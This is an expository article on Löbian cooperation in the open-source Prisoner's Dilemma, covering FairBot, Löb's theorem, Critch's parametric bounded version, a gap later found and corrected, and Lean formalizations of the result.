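# Löbian cooperation with bounded proofs and with probabilities

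## How two programs can cooperate by proving things about each other

Löbian cooperation is a way for two programs to cooperate in a game that normally rewards betrayal. Each program reads the other's source code, searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The name comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic that guarantees the proofs exist. The subject belongs to both game theory and provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

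### The game and its source-code version

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Column player: C | Column player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
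| **Row player: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's own score by one point and lowers the other player's by two, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. The game is played only once, so players can't punish a defector in a later round and have no reputation to protect.

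Now suppose the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before it moves. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when the economist Ken Binmore modelled players as Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before play, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) traces the first cooperative solution to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, who each described a program that cooperates if and only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

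Moshe Tennenholtz came up with the same program in 2004 and put it in a more general setting, where choosing a program is itself a game between the people who submit them. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by switching to a different one. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because each player earns 2, and a player who switched to any other program would face a CliqueBot that defects and earn at most 1. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so access to source code adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing the one in which both defect.

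CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text, so two copies defect against each other if one has an added comment or has been translated from C++ into Python. One could give CliqueBot a list of approved opponents, but someone would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. But the forum post *Intuitive cooperation* points out that if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

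FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. LaVictoire's post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which announced the 2014 paper, traces the program to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always plays C, because a proof that CooperateBot plays C is very short. FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is much less obvious. Each FairBot cooperates only after it finds a proof about the other, and neither is instructed to go first, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, without giving hints, and all of them, like Critch, got it wrong at first.

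### Provability, seen from outside and from inside

Explaining why the two FairBots cooperate requires an exact definition of proof. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the natural numbers, together with the rules of first-order logic. A sentence φ is provable in PA, written PA ⊢ φ, if a finite sequence of steps leads from the axioms to φ. The expression PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA, made from outside the system.

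PA's language describes only numbers, so to express claims about proofs in it, we assign every sentence and every proof a code number (its Gödel number). Arithmetic can then be used to check mechanically whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another. This lets us write an arithmetical sentence that means "some number codes a PA proof of φ", usually abbreviated □φ and read "box φ". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that this notation is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

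□φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ, but only □φ is a sentence that can appear inside a PA proof, as a premise or as half of an implication. PA can also fail to prove things about □φ that an outside observer accepts. Most mathematicians take PA to be sound, meaning that every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. An observer who accepts this also accepts "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ. But PA may not prove the corresponding sentence, □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem determines when it does.

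Three rules govern the box:

- **Necessitation.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof of φ is a finite object with a code number, and PA can check by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(a → b) → (□a → □b). To get a proof of b, put a proof of a after a proof of "a implies b" and add one line.
- **Inner necessitation.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation turned into a theorem of PA, and establishing it means carrying out the argument for necessitation within arithmetic. The textbook puts the work at about a dozen tedious pages.

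Necessitation and inner necessitation are easy to confuse. Necessitation requires a proof of φ, while inner necessitation is a single implication that PA proves whether or not φ has a proof.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel showed that a sentence asserting its own unprovability is true but unprovable, if PA is consistent. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Henkin's sentences satisfy this condition by construction, so they are all provable.

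Löb's theorem seems wrong to most people at first. A reader of *Intuitive cooperation* objected that one can safely assert "if I tell you that 2+2=3, then 2+2=3", because one would never say that 2+2=3. But if PA proved "if 2+2=3 is provable, then 2+2=3", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=3. Since PA refutes 2+2=3, the conditional amounts to the claim that PA never proves 2+2=3, which is equivalent to PA being consistent. The example therefore gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

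The proof needs one more tool, the Diagonal Lemma, which produces self-referential sentences. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "my own code number has this property". Take the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ", and call the resulting sentence S. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines, in the order in which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets them out:

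1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the Diagonal Lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), by **necessitation** from line 2.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), by **distribution** from line 3.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), by **distribution** again, applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □S → □□S, by **inner necessitation**.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by the assumption.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
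10. S, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □S, by **necessitation** from line 10.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument uses necessitation twice, distribution twice and inner necessitation once. It uses the assumption only at line 8, so the forum post *Löb's Lemma* presents the earlier part as a separate lemma that holds for any φ.

Löb's proof has the same structure as Curry's paradox, with "provable" in place of "true". The paradox uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The paradox can prove anything because it allows the step from "φ is true" to φ for every φ. PA has no general rule for going from □φ to φ, so the theorem yields φ only when that step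 is supplied as line 8.

### FairBot against FairBot

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves φ, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, from FairBot's source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ.

Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, regard it as a "tidy logical accident" that the two programs here are the same, and they give a second proof that doesn't require identical programs. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two separately written versions of FairBot. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). A proof of A ∧ B also yields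 a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Barasz and colleagues call this step a tautology, though strictly it requires necessitation and distribution. Chaining the two implications gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem then gives A ∧ B.

We can now conclude that the programs really cooperate without having to trust PA. FairBot₂ cooperates because a proof of A exists, and FairBot₁ cooperates because a proof of B exists.

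The programs do not settle on mutual defection, though it looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation, because FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects only if it finds none. A matching argument for defection would therefore need PA to prove that no proof of cooperation exists. PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, since that would prove PA's own consistency. LaVictoire gives the same explanation.

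The argument doesn't rely on comparing source code, so it still holds when a FairBot is written differently. FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and so do FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems share a sufficiently strong common core. The reasoning is short enough to check by hand, and computers have also checked it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites a formalisation by Berns (2026) of the 2014 paper's agents in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

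### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, which means it never receives the payoff of 0 in the matrix. FairBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements.

LaVictoire asks only that the system be consistent, which is a weaker demand. Consistency is enough against an opponent that halts. If such an opponent defects, a finite computation shows it, PA can turn that computation into a proof of defection, and a proof of cooperation would contradict it. Against an opponent with an endless search of its own, consistency is not enough. Take PA and add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem the enlarged system is still consistent. Now let the opponent cooperate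 if and only if PA proves 2+2=3. It never will, but the enlarged system proves that it does, and a FairBot relying on that system cooperates and gets nothing. (Oddly, Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot with this very system as one that still achieves mutual cooperation with sounder FairBots.)

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium because FairBot is unexploitable. The only payoff above 2 is the 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and no player can get that against FairBot. If one player replaces FairBot with CooperateBot, both still receive 2. The definition therefore has to require only that no switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, as it does in Duclaux and colleagues. Critch's stricter definition requires every replacement to lower that payoff, so two FairBots would not qualify.

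FairBot earns 2 points against CooperateBot, when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and propose a variant, PrudentBot, that defects against CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot.

### Two idealisations

The 2014 theorem concerns a FairBot that no computer could run, because its search for proofs has no limit. Against DefectBot, which always plays D, no proof of cooperation exists, so FairBot searches forever and never reaches its instruction to defect. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic instead of running programs. An agent cooperates if its formula, applied to the opponent's code number, is true, and defects if it is false. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes the same idealisation as giving each player a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reveals whether any given computation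 ever stops. A real program would have to stop searching at some point, like FairBot_k, which defects if it finds no proof of cooperation of at most k characters. The 2014 paper states that bounded versions of Löb's theorem are well known to logicians and that all its results carry over "with the right parameters", but it leaves the construction to the reader. The twelve lines above do not limit the length of any proof, and each use of a rule may make proofs longer.

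The other idealisation is that FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects, even when there is excellent evidence that the opponent is almost certain to cooperate. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that a program facing unfamiliar code may need graded confidence about what that code will do before any proof is available. The program could cooperate once its confidence passes a threshold, but line 8 and the three rules concern provability, and it is not obvious that probabilities obey anything similar. Some later work therefore starts from a different result, Payor's lemma. Barasz and colleagues listed the probabilistic case among their open problems and expected it to raise further complications, since programs that reason with probabilities can also randomise their moves and so have more outcomes to bargain over.

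## Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

FairBot_k always finishes its search, because only finitely many texts have at most k characters. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on a version of Löb's theorem that limits the length of every proof involved. Several people told Critch they expected such a version to hold. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls being a little suspicious, since nobody had produced a satisfactory proof and some claims are hard to write up because they are false. Critch eventually proved a bounded theorem that applies to FairBots, but it needs conditions that Löb's original does not. One of those conditions was too weak, and nobody noticed for ten years.

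### Why a single budget is not enough

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch imagines a FairBot that searches proofs of up to K = 10^100 characters. Let φ be the sentence "this FairBot cooperates with its copy". As with the unlimited FairBot, PA can prove □_K φ → φ from the source code. But Löb's theorem requires □φ → φ, with no limit on the proof's length. The source code doesn't establish this, because a proof longer than K characters would not affect what this FairBot does.

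No theorem can conclude φ from □_K φ → φ alone, because PA proves this implication for every sentence φ, including the false ones. If some proof of at most K characters proves φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If none does, PA can verify this by checking the finitely many proofs that short, which refutes □_K φ and so proves the implication. A theorem that concluded φ from the implication alone would therefore prove that 2+2=3.

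Critch solves this by replacing the single sentence φ with a formula p(k), which gives a different sentence for each budget k. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". The theorem's premise becomes the single statement that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k). PA has to prove this with one finite proof, which can't check all the proofs of at most k characters separately for every k. For example, if p(k) is 2+2=3 for every k, the premise amounts to the claim that PA never proves 2+2=3, and PA can't prove that. For FairBot, the premise is still easy to prove because the same few lines of reasoning about the source code cover every k.

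A general proof can also be reused for a specific k with little added length. To prove the case k = 1,000,000, we copy the proof and add a line with 1,000,000 in place of the variable. The copy has the same length whatever k is, and the new line grows only with the number of digits in k. The bounded theorem depends on this because it leaves most of a large length limit free for other steps.

Critch allows the budget to be any suitable function f(k), not just k itself. This generality also covers FairBots that add an allowance for the length of their opponent's code.

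The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be, and Critch hoped to just cite that work. It did not quite apply, because sentences about FairBot_k often mention the length limit on the proofs about them. Most of Critch's effort went into working around this problem.

### How to measure a proof

Critch (2016) works with any system S of first-order logic that meets a few conditions on what it can express and how briefly it can do so. An extension of PA meets these conditions.

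The length of a proof is its number of characters. A limit of k lines would not guarantee that a program finishes its search, because a line can be any length and so infinitely many proofs fit within the limit.

S must have a notation in which the number k takes about log k characters, such as binary. (All logarithms here are to base 2.) In the textbook notation for PA, 5 is written as five successor symbols followed by 0, so the name of k is about as long as k. A proof of at most one million characters could hardly contain the name of one million in that notation, whereas in binary it takes only 20 digits.

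Critch also lets S introduce abbreviations during a proof, so a long expression has to be written out only once. Later work did not need this condition.

With these conventions, □_k φ is the sentence of S that means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". A finite search can determine whether □_k φ is true.

Each of the three rules for the box now has a cost:

- **Bounded distribution.** From a proof of "a implies b" and a proof of a, we get a proof of b whose length is the sum of the two lengths plus a constant.
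- **Bounded necessitation.** If φ has a proof of at most n characters, then □_n φ has a proof of at most E(n) characters.
- **Bounded inner necessitation.** S proves that if φ has a proof of at most n characters, then □_n φ has a proof of at most E(n) characters.

E is the proof expansion function. Verifying an n-character proof within S takes a second proof of at most E(n) characters, usually much longer than the first. The size of E(n) depends on S and on how compactly Gödel numbers encode texts.

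The bounded theorem also needs a rule for general statements, which Critch calls quantifier distribution. If "for all k, φ(k)" has a proof, then each particular φ(k) has a proof longer by about a multiple of log k. S must be able to prove this rule too.

### The theorem and its growth condition

The parametric bounded Löb theorem, as Critch stated it in 2016, concerns a formula p(k) with one free variable and a computable function f. The function must outgrow E applied to any multiple of log k: for every constant C, f(k) is greater than E(C·log k) once k is large enough. Write □_f p(k) for "p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters". The theorem is then:

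> If S proves that □_f p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

The premise has the same form as in Löb's theorem, with a limit on the proof's length. The conclusion is weaker in that it holds only for k above the threshold k̂. So a FairBot with a very small budget may fail to find the proof and defect against a copy of itself.

For FairBot_k, f(k) = k, and whether this grows fast enough depends on E. If E is linear or any other polynomial, E(C·log k) is at most a constant times a fixed power of log k, which k outgrows. If E were exponential, say E(n) = 2^n, then E(C·log k) would be k^C, and f(k) = k would fail the condition for every C ≥ 1. So the theorem covers FairBot_k only if S can verify its own proofs with less than exponential expansion.

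### The proof, with lengths attached

The proof closely follows the twelve lines of Löb's original argument, but it must also track several limits on proof length, all of which depend on k.

| Budget | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| a | a multiple of log k | writing out one case of a general proof, with the small constants that distribution adds |
| g | at least a | the limit that appears inside the self-referring sentence |
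| v | E(g) | verifying from within S a proof of length g |
| h | a + g + v | the proof of p(k) that results |
| f | f(k) | the limit in the theorem's premise |

We need g to be large enough to contain a proof that only appears at the end of the argument. A function that grows slightly faster than log k, such as (log k)², is a safe choice because it eventually exceeds *a*, whatever the constant in *a* is. But g must also be small enough to keep h below f. When f(k) = k and E is a polynomial, (log k)² meets both conditions for large k.

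In place of the ordinary Diagonal Lemma, Critch uses a parametric version, which produces a formula ψ(k) such that the sentence for each k refers to the sentence for that same k. Here ψ(k) means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". S proves lines 1 to 7 for all k and lines 8 to 12 for all k above a threshold k̂:

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), by the parametric Diagonal Lemma.
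2. ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), which is one half of line 1.
3. □_a (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by **necessitation** and **quantifier distribution** from line 2.
4. □_g ψ(k) → □_u (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), where u = a + g, by **distribution**.
5. □_g ψ(k) → (□_v □_g ψ(k) → □_h p(k)), by **distribution** again.
6. □_g ψ(k) → □_v □_g ψ(k), by **bounded inner necessitation**.
7. □_g ψ(k) → □_h p(k), from lines 5 and 6.
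8. □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k), because h is at most f for large k.
9. □_g ψ(k) → p(k), by the theorem's premise.
10. ψ(k), because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □_g ψ(k), by **necessitation** and **quantifier distribution** from line 10.
12. p(k), from lines 9 and 11.

The parameter first saves space in line 3. Line 2 is a general theorem with one proof of fixed length, so S can prove that each of its cases has a proof of length a. If each k needed a separate proof, we would have no reason to expect the proofs to be this short.

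The proof lengths add up at lines 4 and 5. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length g. Joining it to the proof from line 3 gives a proof of □_g ψ(k) → p(k). To get p(k), we also need a proof of □_g ψ(k), and line 6 provides one of length v. E is used only here, and it is applied to g, which is close to log k in size. S never has to verify a proof as long as the whole budget, which would be impossible within that budget if verification makes proofs longer.

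Line 8 has no counterpart in Löb's proof, where the box sets no limit on proof length and we could apply the premise to "p has a proof" at once. Here the premise applies only to proofs of at most f(k) characters, so S must first prove that the proof just constructed is short enough.

The first ten lines form a single finite proof of "for all k > k̂, ψ(k)". Line 11 uses quantifier distribution to conclude that each case has a proof of length a. For large k this length is within g, so the self-referring sentence has a proof of the length it mentions. If this step needs a higher threshold than line 8 did, we raise k̂.

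FairBot_k's own search must also succeed, so p(k) must have a proof of fewer than k characters as well as being true. For large k, this follows from line 12 in the same way. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters.

### A worked budget with invented constants

The following numbers are invented to show how the lengths interact. Suppose that a is 1,000·log k characters, that we can take g to be the same size, and that f(k) = k. Suppose also that verification makes a proof ten times as long, so E(n) = 10n. Then v is 10,000·log k, and the total h is 12,000·log k. The argument works if k is at least 12,000·log k.

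If k = 2^20, a little over one million, then log k is 20, so a and g are 20,000 characters each and v is 200,000. The total of 240,000 is well within the budget. At k = 2^16, or 65,536, the total is 192,000 characters, almost three times the budget. The total equals the budget when k is a little over 212,000.

The result is very sensitive to E:

| Expansion E(n) | Condition on k | Met from about |
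|---|---|---|
| 10n | k ≥ 12,000·log k | 212,000 |
| n² | k ≥ 1,000,000·(log k)² + 2,000·log k | 880 million |
| n^16 | k ≥ 10^48·(log k)^16 + 2,000·log k | 10^87 |

All three expansions satisfy the theorem's growth condition, so each has a threshold. But 10^87 characters is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no program will ever search proofs of that length. Since the conditions in the table are sufficient but not necessary, a more efficient proof might succeed at a much smaller k. I included the sixteenth power because the best proven bound for a concrete version of arithmetic has that degree.

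### An objection, a gap and a correction

The first published criticism, Stevens's *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016), concerned the threshold k̂. Stevens accepted that Critch's theorem might be true and its proof correct, but argued that k̂ might be a non-standard number. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. First-order axioms can't rule these models out. The proofs could be non-standard too. A non-standard proof counts as a proof inside such a model, but from outside it is infinitely long. FairBot_k would then cooperate with its copy only after a search that no real computer could finish.

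The objection doesn't apply to the theorem above, because k̂ is an ordinary number that we choose from outside S. It appears as a numeral in S's theorem, which has a finite proof. Whatever S proves holds in all its models, including the ordinary numbers, so p(k) holds for every ordinary k above k̂. Stevens instead placed the threshold inside the statement that the model interprets, where it could be non-standard. The objection would be stronger if S proved only that some threshold exists and we had no reason to trust S about ordinary numbers.

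The theorem was published in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in April 2019, in Critch's paper *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Seven years later an AI system found a gap in the proof. Levine had set up the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository to draw mathematicians into AI safety and was collecting open problems for it. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of candidate problems in one night, and Levine asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit them. Levine reports that Sol found the gap while checking a problem about the bounded theorem and proposed a repair, MAIS-P2. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July.

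Levine doesn't describe the faulty step, but the resulting open problem refers to "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem", which suggests that the step is line 8. The 2016 statement requires only that f(k) actually outgrow the other budgets. But line 8 is a theorem of S, so S itself must prove that h is at most f for all k above k̂. S may be unable to prove this even if it is true and S can verify it for each k separately.

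A small example shows that the difference matters. Define f(k) to be k if no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in S, and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, the first case always applies, and f(k) is simply k. It therefore grows fast enough for any polynomial E. Now let p(k) be the sentence "no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in S". S proves the theorem's premise by considering two cases:

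- If p(k) holds, then the implication □_f p(k) → p(k) holds as well.
- If p(k) fails, then f(k) is 0. No proof has zero characters, so □_f p(k) is false and the implication holds again.

If the theorem applied, S would prove p(k) for all k above some threshold. A number that coded a contradiction would make p(k) false for every larger k, so S would also prove that no number codes a contradiction. S would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The bounded version of Löb's theorem therefore fails for some definitions of f if f is only required to grow in fact, not provably.

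The example also shows that Stevens was right to worry about non-standard numbers, although the problem is with f, not k̂. S can't prove that this f keeps growing because, in some non-standard models, a non-standard number codes a contradiction and f is 0 from there on. If the hypothesis requires S to prove the growth condition, it excludes such functions and line 8 is valid.

FairBot_k is not affected in the same way, because its budget is written simply as k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any given power of log k. The argument still has to show that some actual system verifies its own proofs with only polynomial expansion.

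### Proofs checked by computer

Critch assumed this efficiency instead of proving it. Duclaux and colleagues list the assumptions behind the 2019 version: S can express every computable function, write k with about log k symbols, use abbreviations, and verify a proof of length n with a proof whose length is proportional to n. The last assumption is much stronger than the others, and whether PA satisfies it depends on details of the notation and the coding.

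Two projects have since formalized the theorem in Lean. The earlier one is *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Duclaux, Formenti, Cobben, Schölkopf and Jin. According to Levine, it proves a version of Critch's theorem in a proof calculus designed for the purpose. Such a proof confirms that the reasoning works in that calculus, but it doesn't establish how long the corresponding proofs are in PA, where the axioms and rules are already fixed.

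*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* closes this gap for a concrete system. Duclaux and colleagues add two constants to PA, one for each move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1. Each proof is a tree with a finite set of formulas at each node. A proof's length is the total number of symbols at its nodes, so a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and only finitely many proofs are within any given length limit.

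Their theorem covers the case f(k) = k. Suppose the system proves, for all k above some number k₁, that □_k φ(k) → φ(k). Then there is an ordinary number k₂ such that φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂. The theorem thus gives a separate short proof for each budget k, which is what a FairBot_k needs to find. Critch's conclusion is slightly different, since it provides one general proof for all large k.

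Duclaux and colleagues assume none of Critch's efficiency conditions. Their system extends PA, so it can express every computable function. They use binary numerals and no abbreviations. They replace linear verification with a weaker bound, which they prove. If a sentence has a proof of length n, the system can prove that fact with a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is bounded by a power of log k. The sixteenth power of that bound is still a power of log k, so it grows more slowly than k.

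This bound took by far the most work. The first 23,000 or so lines of Lean defined the system and proved the bounded Löb theorem assuming bounded inner necessitation. Removing that assumption took another 96,000 lines.

AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of the code, while the human researchers designed the definitions and statements. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, accepted the whole development with no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A reader who relies on the result therefore has to trust the kernel, an existing library of mathematical logic and ten new definitions, but not the agents. The definitions require trust because a computer can't check whether a formal statement of "proof of at most k symbols" has the intended meaning.

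For a budget of k, the bounded theorem no longer depends on Critch's original proof or on unproved assumptions about efficiency, at least in this version of arithmetic. For other functions f, one has to show that the system proves the growth condition. Neither version of the theorem gives a value for the threshold.

### How large is the overhead?

Levine poses an open problem, MAIS-01, about proof lengths in the original Löb theorem, where □ places no limit on the length of a proof. If a system has a proof of □P → P with at most k symbols, Löb's theorem guarantees that it also has a proof of P. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P.

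We can see roughly where the extra length comes from in Löb's twelve lines. Lines 1 to 7 involve only P and the self-referring sentence, so their length depends on |P| and not on k. The given proof of □P → P, which has k symbols, is used at line 8. At line 11 the system has to verify the entire proof up to line 10, including those k symbols. This suggests an upper bound of about E(k + t), where t depends on |P|, plus smaller terms. If E is a polynomial and t grows polynomially with |P|, the extra length is polynomial too.

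Levine wants a polynomial bound with explicit constants for a standard system, which would "turn the Löbian argument from a possibility theorem into a budget". Knowing that the degree is at most 16 isn't enough for that. The invented example above shows how much the thresholds can differ between polynomials, and a large coefficient would raise them further. Verification may also grow more slowly than degree 16 suggests. The bound may reflect choices that made the Lean proof manageable, and a better encoding or a more careful count could lower it.

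A version of the problem specific to FairBot is to choose a system and a coding, establish the growth condition inside the system, and calculate an explicit k̂ above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have shown that a threshold exists for their system but haven't calculated it. Levine suggests starting with an experiment on a much weaker system, where a computer could search all short proofs about two given programs and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer and longer programs would show whether the threshold appears to grow polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

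## Cooperation between programs with finite proof budgets

The bounded theorem extends the cooperation result for two FairBots to programs that always halt. It also determines the behavior of some other proof-searching programs, several of which do the opposite of what their descriptions suggest.

### Two copies of FairBot_k

In pseudocode, FairBot_k looks like this:

```
def FairBot_k(opponent):
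    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a proof that opponent(FairBot_k) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

Here opponent(FairBot_k) stands for the move that the opponent makes after reading FairBot_k's source code. Later papers call FairBot_k DUPOC or DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) have it search for a proof by checking texts in alphabetical order. This search always ends, but it would take impractically long because an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10^1699 texts of up to 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues chose alphabetical order for simplicity and expect their results to hold for provers that search more cleverly. A faster prover would still have to find a proof whenever one exists within the budget, because the argument for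 cooperation relies on this.

If k is very small, no useful proof fits within the budget, so two copies of FairBot_k defect. Most people expect them to defect for large k too, because a proof that the other copy cooperates would apparently have to describe that copy's own proof search, which would involve describing another search, and so on. This endless regress could not fit in k characters, so both copies would use up their budgets and defect.

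A proof that FairBot_k cooperates with itself does not have to retrace the opponent's search. The bounded version of Löb's theorem requires only a proof that, for every k, if "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" has a proof of at most k characters, then it is true. Critch's proof system S can prove this from the source code, because FairBot_k finds such a proof if there is one and then returns C. For large k, the sentence therefore has a proof short enough for both copies to find, and they cooperate.

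Critch presents the result as a challenge to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose two copies run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, so neither move affects the other. By causal reasoning, a copy would do better to print D and collect 3 points. Critch replies that no program can get this outcome against FairBot_k. A program that prints D differs from the cooperating copy in its source code or behavior, and FairBot_k would find no proof that it cooperates.

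### Fair programs with different code and different budgets

A designer can't expect every opponent to run the same code or have the same proof budget. Critch's general theorem covers both differences, but it requires a slightly larger budget. A program with parameter k now searches through proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function.

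A program A_k is G-fair if S proves the following for every opponent:

> If "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, then A_k cooperates with the opponent.

The definition concerns what a program does, so it applies to programs in any language and with any internal structure. FairBot_k with the larger budget is G-fair. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because it cooperates whether or not a proof exists, so a G-fair program can be exploitable. DefectBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even when there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. PrudentBot isn't G-fair either, because it requires more than a proof of cooperation.

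The theorem states that for any two G-fair programs A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r. The proof expansion function E must satisfy the same growth condition as before, and G must be large enough.

The allowance G matters when the budgets are very unequal. Suppose plain FairBot_n, with n = 1,000, meets FairBot_m, where m is a number with 5,000 binary digits. To prove anything about FairBot_m, FairBot_n has to write down a sentence that names it. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so no proof about this opponent fits within 1,000 characters. FairBot_n therefore defects, and so FairBot_m defects too. Raising both budgets doesn't solve the problem, because for any n, m can be too long to write in n characters. An allowance that grows with the opponent's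 code gives each program enough room for proofs about the other.

The proof has to deal with a further difficulty: the bounded theorem handles formulas with one parameter, but a match now has two. Critch combines all the matches above a given size into one sentence. Let p(k) be "for all m and n above k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other". Choose an increasing function f that satisfies the growth condition in the bounded theorem but grows more slowly than k. The argument then goes as follows:

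1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters.
2. Apply this general proof to a particular m and then to a particular n. By Critch's count, each step about doubles the length and adds the digits of the new number. This gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate, with at most 4f(k) + 2·log m + log n characters plus a constant.
3. B_n can search proofs of up to n + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of A_m's code. That code contains the number m, so ℓ is greater than log m. If G is large enough, the proof from step 2 fits within the budget for all large m and n.
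4. B_n is G-fair, so it cooperates. The same reasoning applies to A_m.
5. S has now proved □_f p(k) → p(k) for all large k. By the bounded theorem, S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

Critch requires G(ℓ) to be greater than 6·f(2^ℓ), which can be large. If E is linear, f(k) = (log k)² and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² are suitable, and an opponent with 1,000 characters of code adds 7 million characters to the budget. If E has degree 16, the highest that Duclaux and colleagues' bound allows, we could use f(k) = (log k)^17 and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ^17. The same opponent would then add 7·10^51 characters.

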